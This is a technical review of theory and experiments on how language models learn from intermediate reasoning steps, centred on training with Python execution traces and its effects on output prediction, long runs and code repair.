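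Wies and colleagues extended their positive result from parity to every function in P, using the output of each gate in a circuit as a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) showed that even a linear model, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum, can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable steps. He also trained a simple network without attention on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right, compared with a published figure of 5.3 percent for GPT-4.

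Malach defines a function's "length complexity" as the number of intermediate tokens it requires. Using fewer tokens can make the function harder to learn. For example, writing the parity after every ten bits instead of after every bit makes the chain a tenth as long, but each step is then a hidden-parity problem over ten bits. The computation needed to learn a step grows exponentially with the number of bits it covers. Similarly, a narrated trace that summarizes a loop gives the model less text to learn from but more to work out in each step.

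### How many examples a learner needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a chain of thought as one fixed rule applied T times. Each time, the rule takes everything so far and outputs the next bit. The last bit is the answer. The learner is given a class F that contains the rule, but not the rule itself. The paper measures the size of F by its VC dimension, D, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in F can produce every possible combination of outputs.

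Their theorem covers a learner that sees complete chains and picks any rule in F that reproduces all of them. For any F and T, with probability at least 1 - δ, that rule gives wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of new inputs if the number of examples m is of the order:

```
m = O( (1/ε) · ( D · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) )
```

The O means "up to a constant factor". For a learner that sees only answers, the corresponding bound has T in place of log T, and this linear dependence on T is sometimes unavoidable. For every D and T, Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of rules in which any learner given fewer than DT/2 answer-only examples will, for some rule in the class, have an error rate of at least 25 percent with probability at least 0.8.

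The difference comes from how many ways the rules in F can behave. On N different texts, that number is at most about (eN/D)^D, where e is about 2.718. If the training data includes the chains, the mT texts to which the rule responded are known, so N is mT. If the data includes only answers, each input could have led to any of about 2^T partial chains, so N is about m · 2^T. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of possible behaviors, so it grows with log T in the first case and with T in the second.

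The theorem assumes that one rule in F produced every step of every chain without error, and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Because of the second assumption, it gives no guarantee for lists longer than those in training. The single-rule assumption fits execution traces well, because a Python interpreter follows the same rules at every step. It fits a narrated solution to a word problem less well, because the opening plan did not come from executing anything.

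A program also stays the same length however long its trace becomes. Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of rules that can imitate any program of a given length. When the training examples include intermediate steps, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length and at most weakly on its running time. They think the biggest advantage of steps may be the saving in computation. For rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold, standard linear programming can find a rule that fits the steps. Without the steps, no efficient algorithm can learn the same functions, again under cryptographic assumptions.

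Later work has made these counts more precise. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with steps the number of examples need not depend on T at all. They also showed that with answers alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the class, so steps don't always save many examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that, for chains of bits, getting an entire chain right requires no more examples than learning a single step, up to a constant factor. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach that minimum with a simple method, training several predictors on random resamples of the data and letting them vote on each token. In the worst case, a single predictor that fits all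 the training chains can still need the extra factor of log T.

### Wrong, mixed and short chains

These results compare correct steps with no steps. Theorists have done much less work on whether correct steps are better than mostly correct ones, which is the harder question for execution traces.

An earlier paper, *CoT Information* by Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), measures how much the steps reveal. It considers the rules that give wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs and takes the one hardest to tell apart from the true rule. If that rule's steps and answer both match the true ones on a fraction p of inputs, the information is -log p. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to this quantity. For example, if ε is 1 percent and that rule differs from the true one in its steps or answer on half of all inputs, the information is about 0.69. Answers alone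 would give about 0.01, so the learner needs roughly 69 times fewer examples when it sees the steps.

The information is never less than ε, so correct steps cannot hurt a learner whose class contains the true rule. Steps unrelated to the answer give no advantage. But steps can hurt if no rule in the class can reproduce them. The paper gives a case in which some rule gets every answer right but every rule gets the steps wrong on every input. A learner that tries to match the steps then has no basis for choosing among the rules, and would do better to ignore the steps. This could happen because the steps are faulty, or because they are accurate but too difficult for the model.

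The same paper also considers steps altered by random errors, such as human annotators' mistakes. It proves that any learner needs at least a certain number of examples, and that this minimum rises as the steps become less informative. But the minimum may not be enough to learn from, so we can't use it to predict how much harm would come from, say, one wrong step in ten. Researchers have had to test that by corrupting steps on purpose.

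Correct steps can also be hard to learn from if they come in different styles. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, one source might give the running parities from the left (1, 1, 0, 1) and another from the right (1, 0, 0, 1). *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) constructs functions that are easy to learn from either of two sources alone. When each source covers a different part of the inputs, and the questions don't reveal which source covers them, no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from the combined data, under cryptographic assumptions. Labeling each training chain with its source doesn't change this.

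This matters for narration because raw traces from one interpreter share a format, while a narrator model might spell out one loop and summarize the next. However, the proof uses functions designed to be hard, so ordinary variation in wording may do little harm. The theorems also assume a learner with no prior training. A pretrained model already predicts ordinary prose well, which could make narrated traces easier for it to learn than raw ones. None of these results settles whether narration preserves the benefit of intermediate steps.

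Training chains can also be too short. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer that learns to fit a line to data by repeated small corrections. The model trains on a limited number of correct steps and must then continue past them. When the prompt has at least as many data points as unknowns, the model learns the exact procedure if the number of training tasks, multiplied by one less than the number of steps in each, exceeds the number of unknowns. For 100 unknowns, that means just over 100 tasks with two steps each, or about 12 tasks with ten steps each. Below that threshold, the model does not recover the full procedure. When the prompt has fewer data points than unknowns, errors can grow without limit as the model continues, and adding training steps can make long runs worse before it makes them better.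 The model is far simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that datasets made up mostly of short runs may not teach a procedure that works on long ones.

In all the learnability results above, the learner is tested on the same procedure whose steps it was trained on. A network that has learned running parity can flip a bit whenever it reads a 1. The proofs don't imply that it will also do better on a logic puzzle or a science question, which is the kind of transfer Jung and colleagues hope for in models trained on traces. Such transfer would require the new task to use some of the same operations and the network to recognize where they apply.

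## Experiments on predicting program states

If models learn a procedure more easily from its steps than from its answers alone, a model trained on traces should be able to execute programs it has never seen. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested this with the more than 1.5 million traced runs they had collected. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on traces written in several formats and compared the results.

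### Three ways to write the same run

The formats differ in how much of the execution history they keep in the model's context. The slightly simplified versions below show how each format handles the second number in the `best_run` example, where `x` is -5.

Full history of states, the scratchpad format from Nye and colleagues:

```
for x in xs              xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  x=-5  run=3  best=3
run = max(0, run + x)    xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  x=-5  run=0  best=3
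best = max(best, run)    xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  x=-5  run=0  best=3
```

Changed variables only:

```
for x in xs              x=-5
run = max(0, run + x)    run=0
best = max(best, run)    (no change)
```

A single state that the model overwrites:

```
given      next line 5   xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  x=-5  run=3  best=3  items read=2
predicted  next line 6   xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  x=-5  run=0  best=3  items read=2
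```

In the first two formats, the model writes one long text and can use all of it for each prediction. In the single-state format, the model receives only the code and the current state, predicts the next state, and continues from that prediction without the earlier ones. The state must therefore contain everything needed for the rest of the run. For the list [0, 0], `x`, `run` and `best` are all 0 on both passes through the loop, so their values don't show whether another number is left. The researchers solved this by adding a count of the items each loop has read.

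The researchers trained models on the single-state format at two levels of detail, lines of code and the smaller bytecode instructions. They trained other versions to predict the program's state up to ten steps ahead.

### Results on short programs

Before training on traces, Llama predicted the whole next state correctly 10.6 percent of the time when working line by line. Training raised this to 96.3 percent, and the bytecode version reached 98.8 percent. The line-by-line model was more accurate at predicting which line would run next (99.5 percent) than at predicting the values of variables (97.7 percent). Beck and colleagues later found the same pattern in models with 1.8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

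The next table shows how well the models predicted the outputs of whole CRUXEval programs. The step counts are averages, apparently over correctly predicted programs only.

| Training | Output right (%) | Output and all states right (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | - | - |
| Answer directly | 49.3 | - | - |
| Full history | 78.7 | 75.5 | 10.8 lines |
| Changed variables only | 79.7 | 76.6 | 11.8 lines |
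| Single state, by line | 73.3 | 73.3 | 8.3 lines |
| Single state, by bytecode | 73.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 instructions |

Every trace format in the table scores at least 24 points higher than direct answering. The difference between full history and changed variables is too small to matter much, since Gu and colleagues estimate that the choice of test programs alone changes a CRUXEval score by about 1.5 points. About 4 percent of the full-history model's correct answers came after a trace with at least one wrong state, even though every trace in its training data was accurate.

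Models can also reach these scores without training on traces. GPT-4 did slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought. Meta's much larger *CWM* was trained on traces, but it scored higher when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3 percent) than when it wrote out a full trace (87.7 percent).

Most of the remaining errors involved strings (pieces of text). A line such as `c = s[7]` reads the eighth character of a string, but a language model receives text as tokens of uneven length, so it can't find the character by counting tokens. Lists are easier because commas separate their items. The single-state model has to find its place in the string again on every pass through a loop, whereas the full history includes the character read on the previous pass. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of the five-point gap between these formats to this difference. The models also made mistakes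 with built-in string methods, such as the one that checks whether a text is in title case.

CRUXEval makes this weakness especially visible because Gu and colleagues built it from 69 library functions, 47 of them string methods, and filtered out difficult arithmetic. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that the problem persisted in a later model trained on traces. Strings made up 46 percent of CRUXEval's outputs but 73 percent of that model's wrong answers. In one case, the model failed to split the text "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. On its own, "-." is a single token, but that token doesn't appear when the tokenizer processes the longer text, so the model has trouble recognizing the separator.

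### How errors accumulate

A single-state model normally has to get every step right, so even a low error rate should add up over a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the standard calculation. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The probability of t correct steps in a row is then p^t, and the number of steps H that the model can complete with probability s is:

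```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that is 96.3 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of getting about 18 steps in a row right, compared with about 690 steps at 99.9 percent accuracy.

Applied to the single-state models on CRUXEval, the calculation gives:

```
by line:      0.963^8.3   = about 0.73   (measured: 0.733)
by bytecode:  0.988^38.8  = about 0.63   (measured: 0.735)
```

The prediction for lines is almost exact, but the bytecode model's accuracy is about ten points higher than expected. Some of that gap comes from using average step counts. If half the programs took 10 instructions and half took about 68, the average would still be 38.8, but the expected accuracy would be 66 percent instead of 63. Leaving failed programs out of the averages probably has the opposite effect, because longer programs are more likely to fail, so the close match for lines could be partly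 luck.

The rest of the gap most likely arises because errors cluster in certain programs rather than occurring independently. Splitting a line into bytecode mostly adds easy steps, such as loading a variable, which raise the average accuracy per step. A call to a string method is still one hard step, because the tracer doesn't record the steps inside it. A model that fails on a program line by line will therefore often fail on it in bytecode too, which would explain why the two versions score almost the same.

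Results on another benchmark show more clearly that the kind of step matters. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested the model on slightly fewer than 100 functions with nested loops from MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. The runs it predicted correctly averaged about 74 lines. At its CRUXEval accuracy of 96.3 percent per line, the model should have completed only about 6 percent of runs that long, but it got 73.1 percent of the outputs right. Its accuracy per line must have been much higher than on CRUXEval, probably because the functions rely less on string methods. The bytecode version got 78.5 percent right. The researchers credit this improvement to computations that break down into easier instructions, although the difference amounts to only about five programs.

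Other studies have also found that a fixed, independent error rate describes model errors poorly. For *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on repetitive tasks such as addition and reversing a list. The p^t rule fit their measurements badly, and their analysis suggests that errors at different steps are correlated. They propose a model in which small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100 percent on short tasks and falls on longer ones.

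Errors can also accumulate faster than the rule predicts. Rahmani selected string functions that the later trace-trained model executed correctly 95.3 percent of the time when run one at a time. If errors were independent, accuracy would be about 91 percent for two nested calls and 79 percent for five, but it was 75 and 25 percent. The model made no errors on 70 test programs that nested five operations on other data types, such as numbers and lists. Rahmani's explanation is that each string operation can change how the text divides into tokens, which makes the next operation harder.

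Much stronger models without a code tool still do worse on longer runs, though length may not be the main cause. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, when a Python program's input was switched to one with a longer trace, 528 answers went from correct to wrong and 147 went from wrong to correct. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the model and the type of question, neither trace length nor the size of the largest state clearly predicted errors.

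### Long runs

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested much longer executions using three small programs. The Collatz program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps needed to reach 1. The binary counter steps four true-or-false variables through their 16 combinations. The Fibonacci program adds the last two numbers of a sequence to get the next. The table shows how many inputs each model got right.

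| Training | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full history | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Changed variables only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Single state, by line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Single state, skipping lines | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

In the longest successful run, the line-by-line model ran the binary counter for 3,038 rounds, which took 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Under the p^t rule, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20,000 steps to have an even chance of doing this. However, the counter's four variables repeat every 16 rounds, and otherwise the model only has to count the rounds. The same model failed on the smaller input of 2,620 for both the counter and the Collatz program. The results show that very long runs are possible, but there were too few inputs to tell how reliable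 they are.

The single state's biggest advantage here is probably that it stays about the same size however long the program runs, so it doesn't run out of tokens. The researchers allowed up to 8,192 tokens of text. Running the counter for 457 rounds takes 2,118 steps, which would leave fewer than four tokens for each step of a written history.

Dropping the history may also prevent old mistakes from causing new ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more often a model made a mistake on the current turn, even when the researchers scored the new addition separately from the total it started from. Showing the model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy. Earlier wrong totals did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before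 answering.

With separate steps, each one can also be checked before the next begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They called the model separately for each move and repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. By their formula, if a model is right 99 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million. Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one, so it would not help with a string operation that the model usually gets wrong.

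### Skipping steps

To reduce the number of predictions, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a model to predict the program state anywhere from one to ten lines later, then had it take the jump with the highest confidence. On CRUXEval, it averaged 2.9 predictions per program, compared with 8.3 for the line-by-line model. Accuracy fell from 73.3 to 60.8 percent but was still higher than when answering directly. On the MBPP functions with nested loops, however, skipping lines scored 43 percent, slightly below the 47.3 percent for direct answers.

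Skipping worked well on two of the long programs. It solved as many Collatz inputs as the line-by-line model while making about 39 percent as many predictions, and for the largest Fibonacci input it needed 160 predictions instead of 414. On the binary counter, it solved only the smallest input.

Many of these failures came from choosing the wrong jumps. The researchers also ran a search that compared the model's predictions with the true states and picked the shortest correct route. It solved all nine counter inputs and needed 1,520 predictions for the longest, instead of 14,055. The search isn't usable in practice because it requires the true states, which already contain the answer. But it shows that the model's predictions often included a correct route that selecting by confidence missed.

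Longer jumps are also harder. The model still predicted fairly well which line it would reach, but it became less accurate about variables and return values. This is the trade-off Malach described in theory, where a shorter chain leaves more to work out at each step. Beck and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their models skipped a larger share of a program's states, and that it fell faster for the 1.8-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model still got 83.2 percent of CRUXEval outputs right when it jumped straight to a specified return line, so skipping may reduce accuracy less in larger models with more training on traces.

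### Whether the skill transfers

The high scores are good evidence that the models learn to execute code, because the test programs differ from the training programs. The experiments can't show whether the models reason better in general, because training and testing use the same task. The main comparison also changes two things at once, since the trace-trained models both learn from program states and write them out before answering. No model was trained on incorrect traces, so the results don't show how much the correctness of the steps mattered.

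Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested transfer in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of coding instructions, either alone or with trace data making up 5 or 10 percent of the mix. They then tested the models on code execution, code writing and the GSM8K word problems, without having them write traces. The table gives the percentage right on the first attempt.

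| Added to the mix | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 66.3 |
| Direct output prediction, 10% | 41.8 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 23.8 | 65.1 |
| Direct input prediction, 10% | 34.8 | 43.8 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 66.0 |
| Changed variables, 10% | 38.8 | 41.8 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
| Changed variables, 5% | 38.0 | 42.9 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 66.3 |
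| Single state, by line, 10% | 38.0 | 39.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| Single state, skipping lines, 10% | 38.8 | 39.4 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 66.2 |

The best result came from adding 10 percent changed-variable traces, which raised GSM8K from 66.3 to 67.5 and HumanEval from 56.7 to 58.5. These gains are too small to support a conclusion. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 1.8 points is three more problems solved. Single-state traces caused losses of similar size, lowering GSM8K by 1.3 points and HumanEval by 3. The researchers saw no conclusive improvement on coding benchmarks. They suggest that gains are more likely on tasks that depend on program state, such as writing tests or using a debugger.

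Training on direct output prediction lowered the model's MBPP score from 52.2 to 23.8, the largest change in the table, but the model probably kept its ability to write code. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 79.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for the model without the extra data.

Even on output prediction, the traces helped little when the model could not write them out. The model trained on the changed-variable mix scored 38.8 percent, compared with 79.7 percent for the model that trained on such traces and wrote them out before answering. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently. Still, it is consistent with what Nye and colleagues found for addition, where training on written steps did not improve direct answers.

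Training in one direction also tended to hurt the other. Training on direct output prediction raised the output score by 5.4 points and lowered the input score by 1.8, while training on direct input prediction raised the input score and lowered the output score by smaller amounts. This was unexpected, since Gu and colleagues had found that models good at one task were usually good at the other. Models can learn to work backward when the training data includes it. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a model on reversed traces, and it reproduced the previous state exactly 87.9 percent of the time, even though several earlier states might have been possible and the scoring accepted only the recorded one. Beck and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model in both directions at once, and it correctly predicted 66.5 percent of CRUXEval inputs and 83.2 percent of outputs.

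## Studies on coding tasks and their conflicting results

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues saw no clear gain in code writing when they added execution traces to a model's training data. Two studies from 2024 had reported large gains on coding tasks, while a broader comparison in 2025 found that traces hardly help. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared their trace-trained models with different baselines.

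### Two studies from 2024

Both studies used models that are now far behind the best, but later work still builds on their trace formats. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NEXT*, worked on program repair, in which a model receives a task description, a buggy program and some tests, and must write a corrected program. They added the trace of a run to the prompt as comments in the code. If `best_run` had `min` instead of `max` in its sixth line, the prompt would include something like this:

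```
def best_run(xs):              # (0) xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]
    run = 0                    # (1) run=0
    best = 0                   # (2) best=0
    for x in xs:               # (3) x=3; (5) x=-5; ...; (9) x=2
        run = max(0, run + x)  # (4) run=3; (6) run=0; ...; (10) run=6
        best = min(best, run)
    return best                # (11) returns 0
```

The comments number the changes in order and skip the middle of the loop. The line with `min` has no comment because `best` never changes there, which points to the bug.

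Ni and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 with a version of the STaR method, keeping the explanations that led to programs that passed the tests. They trained only on tasks that the model had initially solved at most 10 percent of the time. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 explanations per task. The repair rate rose by 26.1 points on tasks made from MBPP and by 10.3 points on tasks made from HumanEval, which they had not used for training.

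| PaLM 2 version | MBPP repair (%) | HumanEval repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training, traces in prompt | 23.2 | 32.2 |
| No training, no traces | 19.0 | 30.3 |
| Trained and tested with traces | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| Trained and tested without traces | 44.1 | 38.1 |
| Trained with traces, tested without | 40.8 | - |
| Trained with traces, no explanations | - | 44.5 |
| Trained with neither | - | 31.4 |

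Most of the gain came from the self-training. The same procedure without traces reached 44.1 percent on MBPP repair, so the traces added only 5.2 points. Without traces in its prompts, the trace-trained model did worse than the model trained without them, so it had evidently learned to use traces but not to perform better in their absence. On the HumanEval tasks, traces added 4.4 points when the model wrote explanations and 13.1 when it did not, so traces and explanations may provide some of the same benefit.

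The tests checked the repaired programs but not the explanations. Human raters reviewed explanations for 104 tasks and found that 27 described the bug completely correctly before training and 48 did afterward. Another 32 were still wrong after training.

In *SEMCODER*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe how a program runs. GPT-3.5 wrote programming problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions, and the team kept the programs that ran. GPT-4o-mini then described runs line by line in ordinary language, and the team kept only the descriptions whose final output matched the real one. They also collected descriptions that worked backward from output to input. They fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on these descriptions and ordinary code-writing examples. They trained a second version, SemCoder-S, on additional coding data.

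In the table, Magicoder-S is an earlier model that started from the same base but was trained mainly on code-writing examples. The scores are the percentage of tasks each model got right on its first attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench, writing | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 47.6 | 72.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| Magicoder-S | 76.8 | 75.7 | 23.3 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
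| SemCoder | 73.2 | 79.9 | 22.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| SemCoder-S | 79.3 | 79.6 | 27.5 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 82.5 | 23.9 | 59.0 | 50.3 |

SemCoder-S beats Magicoder-S by about 20 points at predicting program outputs, but by only four problems on HumanEval, which tests code writing. The two models also trained on different coding problems, so training on descriptions of program execution may not be responsible for the improvement in code writing.

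In another experiment, Ding and colleagues trained the base model on different descriptions of the same programs. It predicted 50.6 percent of CRUXEval outputs correctly with the scratchpad format, 50.9 percent with NExT's, 55.6 percent with a shorter raw trace and 63.5 percent with the verbal accounts. The verbal accounts worked best even though they sometimes reached the right output through faulty reasoning, while the raw traces were correct by construction. The size of the dataset may matter, though, since Armengol-Estapé and colleagues later reached 78.7 percent with the scratchpad format, using a somewhat larger model and more than 1.5 million runs.

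### Five trace formats and three models

*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared five formats on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B: NExT's comments, a separate listing of the variables after each line, a shorter listing of only the changed variables, and two versions of SemCoder's verbal accounts.

The models first learned to repair buggy contest programs, with the trace of a failing run in the prompt, and then trained on ordinary examples of the final task, such as writing code. One control went through both stages without traces, and another skipped the repair stage. The table shows some results for two of the models. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, and the LiveCodeBench scores are for writing solutions to its easy problems.

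| Model and training | MBPP repair | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, no training | 17.7 | 71.9 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| No repair stage | 25.4 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Both stages, no traces | 39.2 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| Both stages, NExT format | 37.6 | 76.7 | 44.0 | 36.1 |
| Both stages, SemCoder format | 40.5 | 76.4 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama, no training | 20.1 | 58.6 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
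| No repair stage | 24.9 | 73.7 | 44.1 | 18.1 |
| Both stages, no traces | 29.1 | 59.1 | 31.6 | 8.4 |
| Both stages, NExT format | 29.1 | 61.4 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| Both stages, SemCoder format | 29.4 | 61.9 | 33.4 | 14.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that traces do not significantly improve code writing. They report that models without trace training did best in 7 of 9 comparisons (three models on three code-writing benchmarks). That count is misleading because the winner in five of the seven was the base model with no fine-tuning, and in the other two it was the model that had skipped the repair stage. At least one trace format beat the matched control, which had both training stages but no traces, in all nine comparisons.

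In each of nine code-writing comparisons, at least one of five trace formats beat the matched control. This is only weak evidence for traces, because each comparison gave them five chances to beat a single control. If scores varied only by independent chance, this would still happen about one time in five. Counting each format separately, traces beat the control in 31 of 45 comparisons, lost in 13 and tied in one.

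The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In the larger of their two LoRA setups, traces did better in only 15 of the 45 comparisons and worse in 27.

No format did consistently better on the other tasks either. With full training, traces beat the control in 4 of 15 comparisons on MBPP repair and 12 of 30 on CRUXEval. One version of SemCoder's accounts improved repair for all three models, but by at most five of 378 problems.

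Wang and colleagues also supplied traces when models were answering. In one setup, a model wrote eight programs for a contest problem and revised them after seeing how they ran. In another, a second model chose among 16 programs. The controls had the same number of attempts but no traces. Across seven models and four trace formats, traces raised the score in 21 comparisons, lowered it in 21 and left it unchanged in 14. For example, Llama's score rose from 67.7 to 74.6 percent when it revised its programs with NExT's comments, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 88.5 to 84.6 percent when the second model used those comments to choose. Judging from the scores, there were only 26 problems, so each problem is worth almost four points.

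Traces look much more helpful in a test on MBPP repair, where setups using them beat the baseline in 98 of 112 comparisons, by up to 10.85 points. However, the baseline made only one attempt, while most trace setups allowed repeated revision, so the extra attempts alone could have produced the gains.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The choice of control explains much of the conflict between these results. With a matched control, NExT's gain falls from 26.1 points to about five. Wang and colleagues counted 7 wins for models without trace training, but none remain when the control is matched. SemCoder has no control that shows what its execution accounts add to code writing.

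Many of the remaining differences are also small enough to be noise. On a benchmark of 378 problems, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. In the fully trained models, 12 of the 15 MBPP gaps between a trace format and the matched control are smaller than that. Random variation between training runs would add uncertainty.

The base model may matter too. With full training, traces gave better results in 5 of 15 code-writing comparisons for DeepSeek-Coder, 12 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. With LoRA, the counts fell to 2, 5 and 8, but the order stayed the same. DeepSeek-Coder is a specialized coding model and may have had less to learn from traces. But the five formats for each model share one control, so one unusually poor control run could make all five look good.

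Another possibility is that models learn more from traces they write than from traces they only read. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the models write SemCoder's accounts instead of receiving them in the prompt. With full training, all six LiveCodeBench scores rose, by between 1.1 and 13.5 points, but five of six scores fell on MBPP and five of six fell on BigCodeBench. Fine-tuning did the most damage on LiveCodeBench, where Llama dropped from 27.3 to 8.4 percent after training without traces. The written accounts may therefore have limited that damage instead of teaching the model something new. The distinction between reading and writing traces does not explain the conflicting results on code writing.

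The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is that the studies measured different skills. Maimon and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because they gave models the same training budget with and without narrated traces in the training data. The models trained on the traces learned to write the narrations themselves. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough tests.

| Qwen2.5 model and training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | MBPP | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench, writing |
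|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no traces | 48.5 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 41.4 |
| 7B, narrated traces | 75.5 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| 3B, no traces | 37.5 | 36.1 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| 3B, narrated traces | 68.0 | 44.5 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 20.3 |

Output prediction improved by about 30 points, while no code-writing score changed by as much as one point. This fits the SemCoder results and the transfer test by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues. Following a given program and writing a new one seem to be largely separate skills, at least in models of this size.

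Predicting a program's output can still help a model write code if the model uses its predictions to check its own solutions. Maimon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models further on both output prediction and code writing, then had them write several solutions to each contest problem. The model predicted what each solution would print on the sample tests and submitted the one with the most predicted passes. This raised the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points over writing only one solution, but it took much more computation. Running the programs instead of predicting their output worked even better.

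### Traces as an aid to program repair

Execution traces gave mixed results in one study of program repair, where they should be especially useful because they can show where a program first goes wrong. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) found that adding traces to the prompt produced a larger share of correct fixes than the failed test alone in only two of six settings, both with GPT-4 and none with GPT-3.5. On a set of student programs, traces lowered GPT-4's share of correct fixes from 79.1 to 73.7 percent. Failed repairs tended to have longer traces on two of the three datasets. When GPT-4 condensed the traces first, they produced a larger share of correct fixes than the failed test alone in four settings.

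Reported results are better for systems that combine traces with other techniques. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) describes a repair system in which several model agents use traces. With GPT-3.5, the system correctly fixed 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in real Java projects. Most earlier systems fixed fewer, including several built on GPT-4. These systems differ in more than their use of traces, so the totals do not show how much the traces contributed.

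In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) used a stricter control. They took tasks that Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had failed to solve in six attempts, and for which the final program ran but gave wrong results. The models then had six more attempts, in which they either revised a program with its trace added as comments or started afresh each time.

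| Benchmark | Failed tasks, all models | Repaired with traces | Solved by starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 29 |

Traces clearly helped on BigCodeBench. The 299 repairs are 29.5 percent of the failed tasks, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7 percent. The advantage was greatest for the largest model, which repaired 58 tasks with traces, compared with 34 it solved by starting over. With traces, the models resubmitted the same program in 8 percent of repair attempts, compared with 28 percent when they saw only error messages. The researchers ran each setup only once.

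Starting over worked slightly better on LiveCodeBench, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of its tests are hidden, so no trace is available when a program fails them, but traces made almost no difference on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that traces expose mistakes in carrying out a plan but are much less useful when the plan is wrong. In `best_run`, a trace makes the mistaken `min` easy to spot. It would not expose the original program's failure on all-negative lists, because every line does what the programmer intended. The researchers did not classify the causes of the failures, so this explanation is untested.

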